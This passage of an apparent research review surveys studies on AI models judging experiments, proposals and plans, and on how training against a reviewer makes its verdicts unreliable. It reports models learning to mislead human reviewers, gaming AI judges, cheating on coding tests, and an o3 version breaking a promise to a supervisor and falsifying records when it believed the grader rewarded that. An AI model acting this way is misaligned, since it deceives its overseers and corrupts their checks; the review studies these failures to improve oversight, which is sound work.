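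GPT-6 Sol's predictions became unreliable as Qwen's training went on. GPT-6 Sol ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time early in training but only 37% of the time by the end, which is worse than guessing. Training had taught Qwen to make the kinds of proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated. For example, GPT-6 Sol wrongly expected one change to help Nanochat, and the share of Nanochat proposals that included it rose from 30% to 79%.

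Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by occasionally running the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and adding the results to its records. After the first update, the share of proposals with the Nanochat change fell to 8%. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy at the end of training was 61%.

With updates, the trained model's proposals produced a larger average gain than GPT-6 Sol's own, even when GPT-6 Sol had 300 records to learn from. The whole process used 200 real experiments. When GPT-6 Sol instead received 200 records at the start and no updates, the average gain was 14.8 on the researchers' scale, compared with 17.1 with updates. The starting model's proposals had made results worse by 7.9. Predictions therefore provided most of the benefit even without updates, at least up to the point in training where the researchers made this comparison.

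### Experiments in the natural sciences

Predicting results seems to be harder in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some are multiple choice, while others ask for a number or a description of the result. The 15 models tested got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so current models may do better. These percentages look low partly because most of the questions did not offer answers to choose from. When the researchers removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy fell.

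The experts knew much better than the models which questions they could answer. They rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time on those they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The experts' overall accuracy was also only about 20%, so they can have given the highest rating to at most about a quarter of the questions.

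A laboratory could therefore use an expert's rating to decide which experiments to skip. This would also work with a model's predictions, because the models were more accurate on questions that the experts considered feasible, but the models could not identify those questions themselves. Zheng and colleagues, however, found that DeepSeek-V3.2 was more accurate on machine learning solutions when it was more confident.

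Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. When the models wrote their own background notes, accuracy usually fell, because the notes were often irrelevant or misleading.

### Human forecasts before AI

People tried to predict experimental results long before language models could. In a *replication*, researchers repeat a published experiment to see whether the result holds up. In several large replication projects in psychology, economics and other social sciences, researchers bet beforehand on which findings would hold up. In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues combined the data from four of these projects. About half of the 103 findings held up, and the final betting prices correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of the findings.

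People betting on replications did much better than the 48.9% for the panels of experts who compared AI methods, but their task is easier. Unlike someone predicting a new experiment, they know what the first experiment found and how strong the evidence was, and findings with weak evidence are less likely to hold up.

Companies have a similar record when they predict the outcomes of *A/B tests*, in which they show two versions of a website to randomly assigned groups of visitors and compare the results. In a 2017 Harvard Business Review article, Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke reported that only about 10 to 20% of these experiments at Google and at Microsoft's search engine Bing had positive results. Across Microsoft, about a third helped, a third made no difference and a third did harm. Somebody had thought each idea was worth building and testing, so these figures suggest that people are poor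 at predicting which changes will help. The figures may also partly reflect how hard it is to improve a website that a company has already improved many times.

People also reject good ideas. In 2012, a Bing employee suggested changing how ad headlines were displayed. Managers gave the idea low priority, and nobody tried it for more than six months, until an engineer noticed that it would be easy to test. The test showed that the change raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Without the test, the company would not have found out that its managers were wrong. Records of past experiments contain only the ideas that somebody decided to try, so they don't show which rejected ideas would have worked.

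## Judging research proposals and agents' plans

Bing's managers had to judge a single change to a website, but research projects usually take several steps, as do many of the tasks people give to AI agents. A *plan* is a proposal whose later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent moving a company's customer records might plan to copy them to a new database, check the copy, switch the website over and delete the old database. Every step is reasonable, but if the agent deletes the old database before checking the copy, the company could lose its records. A reviewer therefore has to judge how the steps depend on each other as well as the steps themselves.

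### Four standards for a proposal

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reading app helps children learn to read. The researcher proposes to compare the test scores of children whose parents bought the app with those of children whose parents didn't. A reviewer could judge this proposal by any of four standards:

- *Agreement with experts* is whether experienced researchers would give the same verdict.
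- *Soundness* is whether the study could answer its question. This one probably couldn't, because parents who buy the app may also read to their children more.
- *Feasibility* is whether the researcher has the time, money and people to do the work.
- *Success* is how well the work turns out once somebody has done it.

A proposal can meet one standard and fail another. Giving the app to a random half of 10,000 children would be a sound test, but one researcher probably couldn't afford it. A smaller random trial might be sound and affordable but show that the app makes no difference.

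Success takes the most work to measure because somebody has to carry out the proposal or plan. Studies of predicting an experiment's score use success as the standard, but studies of whole research proposals often use one of the other standards.

### Whether models agree with experienced researchers

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same research proposals as people who work on AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred what questions might have prompted 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own and discarded weak ones, leaving 45. Opus then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in total.

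Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and described their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four researchers on each question then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their ratings.

Because the two pairs never talked to each other, Baig and colleagues could check whether a researcher's preferences matched those of people outside the conversation. These are the shares of comparisons in which they did, where guessing would give 50%:

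| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Researchers agreed clearly more often than chance only when they were very sure of their judgements after talking, and there were just 65 such comparisons. For an ordinary pair of proposals, one researcher's preference barely predicted another's.

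Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the clearest cases. A pair of proposals qualified if one researcher was strongly confident in both ratings after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. The team limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals, and the team treated the confident researcher's preference as the right answer.

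To estimate how well other researchers would do, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen member of the other discussion pair. Excluding ties, the proposal with the higher score was the right answer 77% of the time. The figure was 83% when another researcher had rated both proposals, which was true for only 50 of the 92 pairs of proposals.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the right answer 60% of the time, but only at its highest effort setting. At low effort, it scored 48%. The other models' scores went down to about 41%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way, so nearly all the models could have been guessing.

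Part of Fable 5's shortfall may come from misapplying the instructions. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. The researchers had been told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models saw the same instructions but often focused on this anyway in their explanations. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, which is only about three pairs.

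### What more time could change

The researchers spent about six minutes reading each proposal and four minutes discussing it, and the models wrote a few thousand tokens at most. The proposals that Opus started from were for projects lasting about four months, and people deciding how to spend that long would normally read more carefully and look up earlier work. Neither the 77% nor the 60% therefore shows what a thorough review could achieve. The researchers also talked to each other before settling on their ratings, whereas each model judged alone.

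Recordings of the discussions show that in 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More time might resolve many of these disagreements.

Other disagreements would probably remain after a longer review. In 23% of cases, the researchers expected different results, for example when a technique was used in new situations, and only an experiment could show who was right. Another 21% arose because the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility, which an experiment wouldn't settle.

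Models that do well on other tasks don't necessarily agree with these researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance.

However, nobody carried out any of the 135 proposals, so when a model disagrees with the researchers, the benchmark can't show whether the model chose badly or the researchers missed something.

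Jaffe and Sherburn scored research decisions by their results instead. In their main experiment, a model designed a series of experiments for each of eight research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported back. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). The older Claude Opus 5 had scored near chance on Baig and colleagues' pairs, but the two tests used different models and problems. Opus 5.5 also saw the result of one experiment before designing the next, so its success may come more from learning from results than from judging ideas by reading. Still, a model may be able to choose good experiments even if it often disagrees with experts.

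### Whether models can spot an unsound method

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, asked the narrower question of whether a proposed set of experiments could test its hypothesis, even if the hypothesis turned out to be false. A reviewer can often judge this from the text, because faults such as an unfair comparison or an unsuitable measure are visible in the plan.

They reconstructed proposals from papers that researchers had submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. The process had four main steps:

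1. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores for soundness.

2. They labelled a paper sound if its average score was 3 or more and unsound if it was 2 or less, and dropped those in between.

3. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and the planned experiments, staying close to the original wording and leaving out the results.

4. Another model split each extract into separate claims and looked for support in the paper. Ho and colleagues kept an extract if the paper supported at least 70% of its claims.

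A pool of 35,209 submissions yielded 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones. Twelve models then assessed each proposal and gave a verdict. One set of instructions called for a structured assessment. Under a stricter set, the model had to call a proposal unsound unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong.

| Instructions | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Unsound share of approved proposals |
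|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 37% |
| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 28% |

With the standard instructions, the models rejected few of the unsound proposals. An approval multiplied the odds that a proposal was sound by only about 1.2. The strict instructions raised this to about 1.8, but the models then rejected nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals.

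The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-5.4 did fairly well with the standard instructions, approving 74.6% of the sound proposals and 35.4% of the unsound ones, but with the strict instructions it rejected every sound proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 was too lenient with the standard instructions. With the strict ones, it approved 66.4% of the sound proposals and 27.8% of the unsound ones, about as good as GPT-5.4's best result. Both models could therefore tell sound proposals from unsound ones to some extent, and much of the difference between them came from how strictly each judged under the same instructions. A developer would need some proposals with known verdicts to find instructions that suit a particular model.

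The models did notice gross errors. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and altered them so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, as if the study of the reading app had measured arithmetic. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The real unsound papers probably had subtler faults, since their authors had thought them good enough to submit.

An AI system that searched for related papers before scoring a proposal was more balanced than the models that didn't search. But even at its strictest reported setting, it approved 65.7% of the unsound proposals for which it had found enough literature.

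### Reviewer scores as a measure of soundness

The conference reviewers had read complete papers, so they may have given a paper a lower score for soundness because its results were disappointing, even though nothing was wrong with the plan. Ho and colleagues would then count a model's correct approval of that plan as a mistake.

Twelve machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and planned experiments alone. Within this set, the models with the standard instructions approved 64.8% of the proposals the researchers judged unsound and 65.3% of those that were unsound by their conference scores. The models' leniency therefore doesn't depend on the conference reviewers having seen the results.

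Only one researcher judged each proposal, so it is unclear how often a second would have agreed. The low agreement among the AI safety researchers suggests that a second might have reached a different verdict, though soundness is a more specific question than overall quality. Ho and colleagues say that the new verdicts don't show how accurate people can be at this task.

The models might also have memorized the papers during training, since the papers are public. Ho and colleagues tested this using only submissions from 2026 and models trained on earlier data. These models approved 77.5% of the unsound proposals, similar to the figure for the full collection, so memorization is unlikely to explain the leniency. The newest models in the study were from early 2026, and later ones may be better.

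### Ratings before and after the work

Testing whether a proposal's rating predicts how the project will turn out requires completing the project. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from an earlier experiment, in which experts had rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, and the AI-written ones came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

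Each researcher chose some topics they knew and received a random idea from among them, 19 of which were human and 24 AI-written. They had three months to do the experiments and write a short paper. They could change details such as the data, but not the method itself. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. These were the average scores out of 10:

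| Measure | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the projects were carried out, but lower on every measure afterwards. With only 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that chance explains why the AI ideas' scores fell more. Someone choosing by the first ratings would have picked mostly AI ideas without getting better projects.

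The first ratings of individual ideas also correlated only weakly with the later ones. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting later.

Si and colleagues compared the reviewers' comments to find out why scores fell. Reviewers who saw only an idea often assumed it would work. One wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" and then judged the idea as if the experiments had succeeded. Reviewers who saw the results could point out that a method was hardly better than a simple alternative, which nobody could have known from the proposal. They also criticised high computing costs, missing comparisons with other methods, and measures that differed from those in earlier work. A careful reader might have caught some of those problems in the proposal, so the fall in scores reflects shallow reading as well as missing facts.

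Feasibility explains a small part of the gap. Six of the AI ideas called for people to assess the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. One AI idea was to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and an early reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. A later reviewer criticised the finished project because nobody had checked the results by hand. When Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the remaining AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores.

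Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human idea. The difference in time probably didn't cause the gap, because reviewers gave both groups of projects almost the same scores for code quality and for how faithfully they followed the idea. Different reviewers gave the ratings before and after the projects were carried out, but that was true for both kinds of idea. The later scores are still opinions, but they come from reviewers who had seen the results.

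### Checking a plan against written rules

Some planning problems come with a complete list of rules, which nobody has for good research. Such a problem has a starting situation, a goal and a set of allowed actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before the agent takes it, and *effects*, which are the changes it makes. Researchers usually write these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

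A simple program can check a plan for such a problem. The one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks that it can read every action, that each action's preconditions are true when the plan reaches that action, and that the goal is true at the end. A plan that passes all three checks is valid.

A common test problem is to rearrange blocks using one hand. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists its four actions, which are to pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another and unstack it. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table and C is on top of A. The goal is to have A on top of B. This four-step plan works:

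| Step | Preconditions | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | Hand empty, C on A, nothing on C | Hand holds C, nothing on A |
| 2. Put down C | Hand holds C | C on the table, hand empty |
| 3. Pick up A | Hand empty, A on the table, nothing on A | Hand holds A |
| 4. Stack A on B | Hand holds A, nothing on B | A on B, hand empty |

The checker compares each step's preconditions with the state left by the previous step. The preconditions hold at every step, and the final state meets the goal.

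Now suppose the agent proposes the same four actions in a different order: unstack C from A, pick up A, stack A on B, put down C. After the first step the hand is holding C, so it can't pick up A. The checker rejects the plan at the second step without running the plan. A hasty reader might approve it, because each action still seems to have a purpose.

This works because the plan and the rules together contain everything the reviewer needs. The reviewer only has to trace the steps, which computers do reliably. But the verdict can be wrong if the rules are wrong or incomplete. If A is too heavy for the hand and the rules don't mention weight, the checker will approve a plan that fails. Similarly, if a company required an agent to check a copy of the customer records before deleting the originals, a program could reject any plan with those steps in the wrong order, but it couldn't tell whether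 the check would be thorough enough.

A valid plan can also be a bad one. The checker would approve a plan to pick up B and put it down ten times before making any progress toward the goal.

### Models as plan checkers

Language models were bad at checking plans in 2023. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which models approved nearly all the faulty plans. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) cites a later study in which a model's criticism of its own plans could make the results worse, while feedback from a reliable checking program improved them.

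Models were still poor at judging plans in 2024. *ACPBench* (2024) tested them with multiple-choice questions about planning. GPT-4o answered 78.4% correctly overall, but only 52.5% of those about whether a list of actions was a valid plan, which was the hardest of the benchmark's seven tasks.

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind got much better results from models of about the same age. A model wrote a plan, then checked it. If it found a fault, it tried again using its earlier plans and criticisms, until it judged a plan correct or ran out of attempts. A separate program called VAL, which simulates plans much as shown in the table above, determined whether the final plan was valid.

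This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's share of valid plans from 49.8% to 89.3% on problems with three to five blocks, and from 57.2% to 79.5% on problems with up to seven blocks. If the model had approved plans at random, trying again would have helped little, so its verdicts must have been informative.

Bohnet and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to how they asked the model to check the plan. Their instructions listed each action's preconditions and effects, and told the model to go through the plan in order and work out the situation after every step. Like the form that helped Claude models compare patches, these instructions make the model trace each step instead of giving an overall impression.

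The researchers also had Gemini check each block-stacking plan five times and take the majority verdict. The final plans were almost as good as when VAL did the checking. The method was less useful on harder problems. On deliveries of up to eight packages between four cities, it raised the share of valid plans from 18.9% to only 32.8%. A smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, didn't improve at stacking blocks. These results don't directly measure how accurately a model checks plans, because the share of valid final plans also depends on how well it repairs its mistakes.

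Models have since become much better at writing plans. By late 2025, the best ones competed with specialised planning programs, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). Writing a long valid plan requires keeping track of the situation, so these models can probably check plans better than GPT-4o could. But skill at one planning task may not carry over to another. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tested open models on eight tasks, including predicting an action's effects and judging whether a plan reaches its goal, and found evidence of two distinct planning abilities.

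When the rules are available in a formal language, reviewers have little reason to rely on a model's verdict. A checking program is cheaper to run and applies the rules the same way every time, however persuasively a plan is written. The plans it accepts can also be used as training examples. *Governance Records as Supervision* describes training a model on plans that the checker VAL had accepted, and *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) gives a model plans with their rules and trains it to explain why each action is valid.

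### Plans without written rules

Most agents work in places where nobody has written down all the rules. A household robot might plan to slice bread before it has picked up a knife. A person would see the mistake immediately, but a checking program would miss it unless somebody had given it the rule that slicing requires holding a knife.

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) uses one language model to judge a robot's plan and another to revise it before the robot moves. The judge criticises the plan in ordinary language and needs no formal rules or examples of good criticism. The study measures the judge's *recall*, the share of faulty steps that it flags, and its *precision*, the share of flagged steps that are actually faulty. It reports high recall, so the judge accepted few of the faulty steps.

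A judge of this kind relies on general knowledge, so it can recognize that slicing requires a knife but may miss that the knife in this kitchen is in the dishwasher. Similarly, a reviewer looking at a screenshot of a computer agent's task might be unable to tell whether clicking "Delete" will remove a file immediately or ask for confirmation first.

People who supervise such an agent can approve its whole plan at the start or each action as it comes. A reviewer who reads the whole plan can see whether the steps are in a sensible order, but has to approve them before anyone knows what the agent will find. For example, a plan to book a new flight and then cancel the old one looks fine, but the booking might fail. A reviewer who approves each action can see that the booking failed and stop the cancellation, but only if they know why the order matters, and they may lack that context if they see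 only one click at a time.

Requiring approval for every action also produces more interruptions. Suppose an agent takes 20 harmless actions, and the reviewer wrongly stops each one with a 5% chance, independently of the others. The chance of at least one needless stop is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the reviewer checks only the two actions that would be hard to undo, such as a payment and a cancellation, the chance falls to about 10%. The reviewer would not catch mistakes in the other 18 actions beforehand, but someone can correct those once the results are visible. This depends on knowing in advance which actions are hard to undo. An agent or reviewer that mistakes an immediate deletion for one that asks for confirmation would skip the check on an action that is hard to undo.

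## What happens when the author is trained to please the reader

The error rates in earlier sections mostly come from proposals whose authors had not been trained on the reviewer's verdicts. Such training can make a reviewer much less reliable. After Qwen was trained on GPT-6 Sol's verdicts, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy at ranking Qwen's proposed experiments fell from 72% to 37%.

Training an author on a reviewer's verdicts can raise the reviewer's false acceptance rate, because that rate depends on which mistakes the author makes as well as on the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches every coding mistake except those involving time zones. If 5 of an author's 100 bad patches contain only time-zone mistakes, the false acceptance rate is 5%. Training discourages the mistakes that the reviewer catches, so 80 of the next 100 bad patches might contain only time-zone mistakes, which would raise the rate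 to 80%.

Approved proposals can become less trustworthy for three reasons:

- *Selection of lucky errors.* The more proposals a reviewer compares, the likelier it is that the winner is one the reviewer badly overrated. This happens even if the author never learns anything.
- *Learned persuasion.* Training reinforces whatever earned approval, including features that make bad work look good. The false acceptance rate then rises even for a single proposal picked at random.
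- *An aim of pleasing the grader.* The model works out what its grader rewards and does that, even when its users or developers want something else. Its behaviour can change as soon as its beliefs about the grader change.

### How selection finds a reviewer's worst mistakes

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score, and the reviewer scores all the others correctly. A test on 100 ordinary proposals would miss this flaw about 90% of the time. But if the reviewer picks the highest-scoring of *n* proposals, a worthless one wins whenever the group contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

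Considering more candidates also has a benefit, because the best sound proposal in a larger group is usually better. In this example, the proposals are ways to save staff time:

| Candidates | Chance that a worthless one wins | Weekly hours saved by the best sound one | Average hours saved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 15 | 15 |
| 100 | 10% | 25 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 32 | 12 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 39 | Almost 0 |

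Going from 10 candidates to 100 helps, but going to 10,000 removes nearly all the benefit. If the reviewer's errors followed a bell-shaped curve, as in the rule for choosing the top-ranked experiment, more candidates would keep helping on average.

Reinforcement learning also selects for the attempts with the highest scores. It then makes similar attempts more common, so a model can learn to repeat an error that scored well by chance.

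### The 2024 experiment on misleading people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a *reward model* learns to imitate people's ratings and then supplies the rewards.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. They could write tests and run the program, so only the reading task limited reviewers to inspection.

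The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward depended on passing two simple tests. These are the shares of wrong answers that people approved:

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
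| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reviewers approved more of the trained model's answers, but those answers were hardly more often correct. Reviewers used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't making less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model's wrong answers misled reviewers far less often.

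In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the training code and found serious problems. The code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the reading examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model never received the passage at all. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

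Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general-preference reward model, using full passages, a newer model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The hacking also disappeared when they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, so the missing text wasn't its only cause. Accuracy in that run stayed near chance.

The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators often have to work with it. Nobody has repeated the part of the study with human reviewers. The 2024 figures are therefore evidence that people can become easier to mislead when neither the author nor the source of rewards has the necessary facts, but they are weak evidence about training in which both do.

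### Accurate judges that fail in training

Stronger evidence of learned persuasion comes from AI judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b's verdicts as correct and trained smaller judges to imitate them. On ordinary answers, a judge that scored without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b about as well as a smaller judge that reasoned first (0.88 and 0.89, where 1 is full agreement).

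The researchers then used such judges to train other models. When the judges didn't reason, the trained models soon scored nearly full marks from the judge used to train them, while their marks from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

Models trained with judges that reasoned also got higher marks from gpt-oss-120b, which looked like real improvement. But Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one of these models and found that it consistently used a strategy that impressed judges without doing what the user had asked. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, preferred this model's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn it about the strategy, but it still gave high marks.

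### Models that aim to please the grader

A model can learn to persuade one judge without knowing what a judge is. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for a broader behavior they call *reward-seeking*, in which a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one then do the same thing. To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewarded one style of code while users preferred another, and a second copy on documents that said the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted,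 not how AI models behaved, so the models couldn't simply imitate an example.

The *grader gap* is the difference between how often the two copies use a given style:

grader gap = rate when the grader wants it and users don't − rate when users want it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. Teaching a model only what the grader wants would be less informative, because the model might infer that users want the same thing.

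The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap rose during the run, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little.

They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

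| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, on falsifying records, gave a similar result. The method also detected a difference between gpt-oss-120b and a version that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one coding style, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 in the cheating version. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, acknowledges that the evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. The extra training on documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

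The 9% is only partly reassuring for a reviewer. The late version usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it would look honest in a test that clearly rewarded honesty. It might behave differently if it thought the reviewer cared only about results or couldn't spot a broken promise.

Developers may be able to use this sensitivity. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trained models on feedback labelled with how strict the evaluator was, then gave them a "strict" label when testing them. This reduced false positives on a sycophancy test from 47.9% to 21.6% on average, but the results varied greatly between runs, and three of the nine runs hardly improved.

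### Fresh reviewers and retrained ones

A second reviewer catches most of the worthless proposals that the first overrates by chance, if the two make different mistakes. If each independently overrates one worthless proposal in 1,000, both will overrate only one in a million. The chance that 1,000 worthless proposals include at least one that both overrate is about 0.1%.

Learned persuasion is more likely to carry over to new reviewers, because reviewers often share weaknesses. The people in the 2024 experiment approved more wrong answers after the author was trained, even though they hadn't supplied the training rewards. The same was true of GPT-4.1. A new reviewer is therefore a useful test, but a high score from one doesn't prove that the work has improved.

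Developers can also retrain the reviewer on the author's latest work. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. The author tended to exploit the reviewer less with each round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of exploitation remained after the fourth. Keeping the ratings from every earlier round worked best. Models that had learned to exploit an early reviewer often failed to recover in later rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was therefore safer, though it limited how far the model could improve.

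### Auditing verdicts by execution

Retraining requires somebody to find out which approvals were wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that nobody can work this out from the reviewer's verdicts alone. Suppose a reviewer approves 1,000 proposals, and either all are good or 300 are bad. If the verdicts are the same in both cases, the training record is too, so no analysis of that record can tell the cases apart. The proof assumes that nobody has other information about which proposals are good, so a better-informed reviewer or an audit could still help.

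Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits according to a set of rules, with an automatic check that looked at only the last two digits. By the end of training, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of answers were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers only to 97.2%. The researchers deliberately made the task easy to cheat on, so real tasks may need more or fewer audits.

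The choice of audits can matter as much as their number. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a model on programming problems with a cheap check that wrong answers could pass, and used the full test suite for audits. The model attempted each problem 16 times. At the start, about a quarter of all attempts were wrong but passed the cheap check. After 40 training steps, the shares were:

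| Answers audited | Wrong answers that passed the cheap check |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| A third of the passes, picked individually at random | 46–56% |
| A third of the passes, in randomly chosen problems | 36–52% |
| A third of the passes, starting with the problems that had the fewest | Near 0% |

Problems with few passes matter most because training compares attempts at the same problem. If only one of 16 attempts passes, its advantage is 3.75, so training reinforces it strongly, whereas if 15 pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of only 0.25.

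The penalty for a caught error also mattered. A pass earned 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. If the only pass among 16 attempts turns out to be wrong and its reward drops to 0.5, all the attempts have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Li and colleagues instead gave the caught error −2.5, as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above one, so training discouraged the error as strongly as it would otherwise have encouraged it. When they compared the two penalties, auditing the eight problems with the fewest passes at each step, wrong passes ended at 46% with a reward of 0.5 and at 0.04% with −2.5.

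Auditing 20% of the passes was also enough, but auditing 10% left wrong passes at 40 to 45%. Random audits could also work if each error they caught counted for more, to make up for those they missed. But on a second task, they left the model 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than the targeted audits did.

Both studies audited automatic checks and assumed the audits were reliable. The closest measurement for a reviewer that reads proposals comes from the experiment with Qwen, where occasional real experiments recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy GPT-6 Sol had lost.

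That experiment used the audits to improve the reviewer, whereas Li and colleagues used them to change the author's reward. With MONA, rewarding the agent based on audited results would partly restore the incentive for multi-step hacks. Using the results only to measure the reviewer's accuracy would avoid this, though single-step hacks would remain possible.

Random audits also tend to miss rare errors, so it makes sense to audit the winning proposals. Some of these, such as a plan to delete records, may be too dangerous to test by running them.

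### Limiting the training and testing the reviewer first

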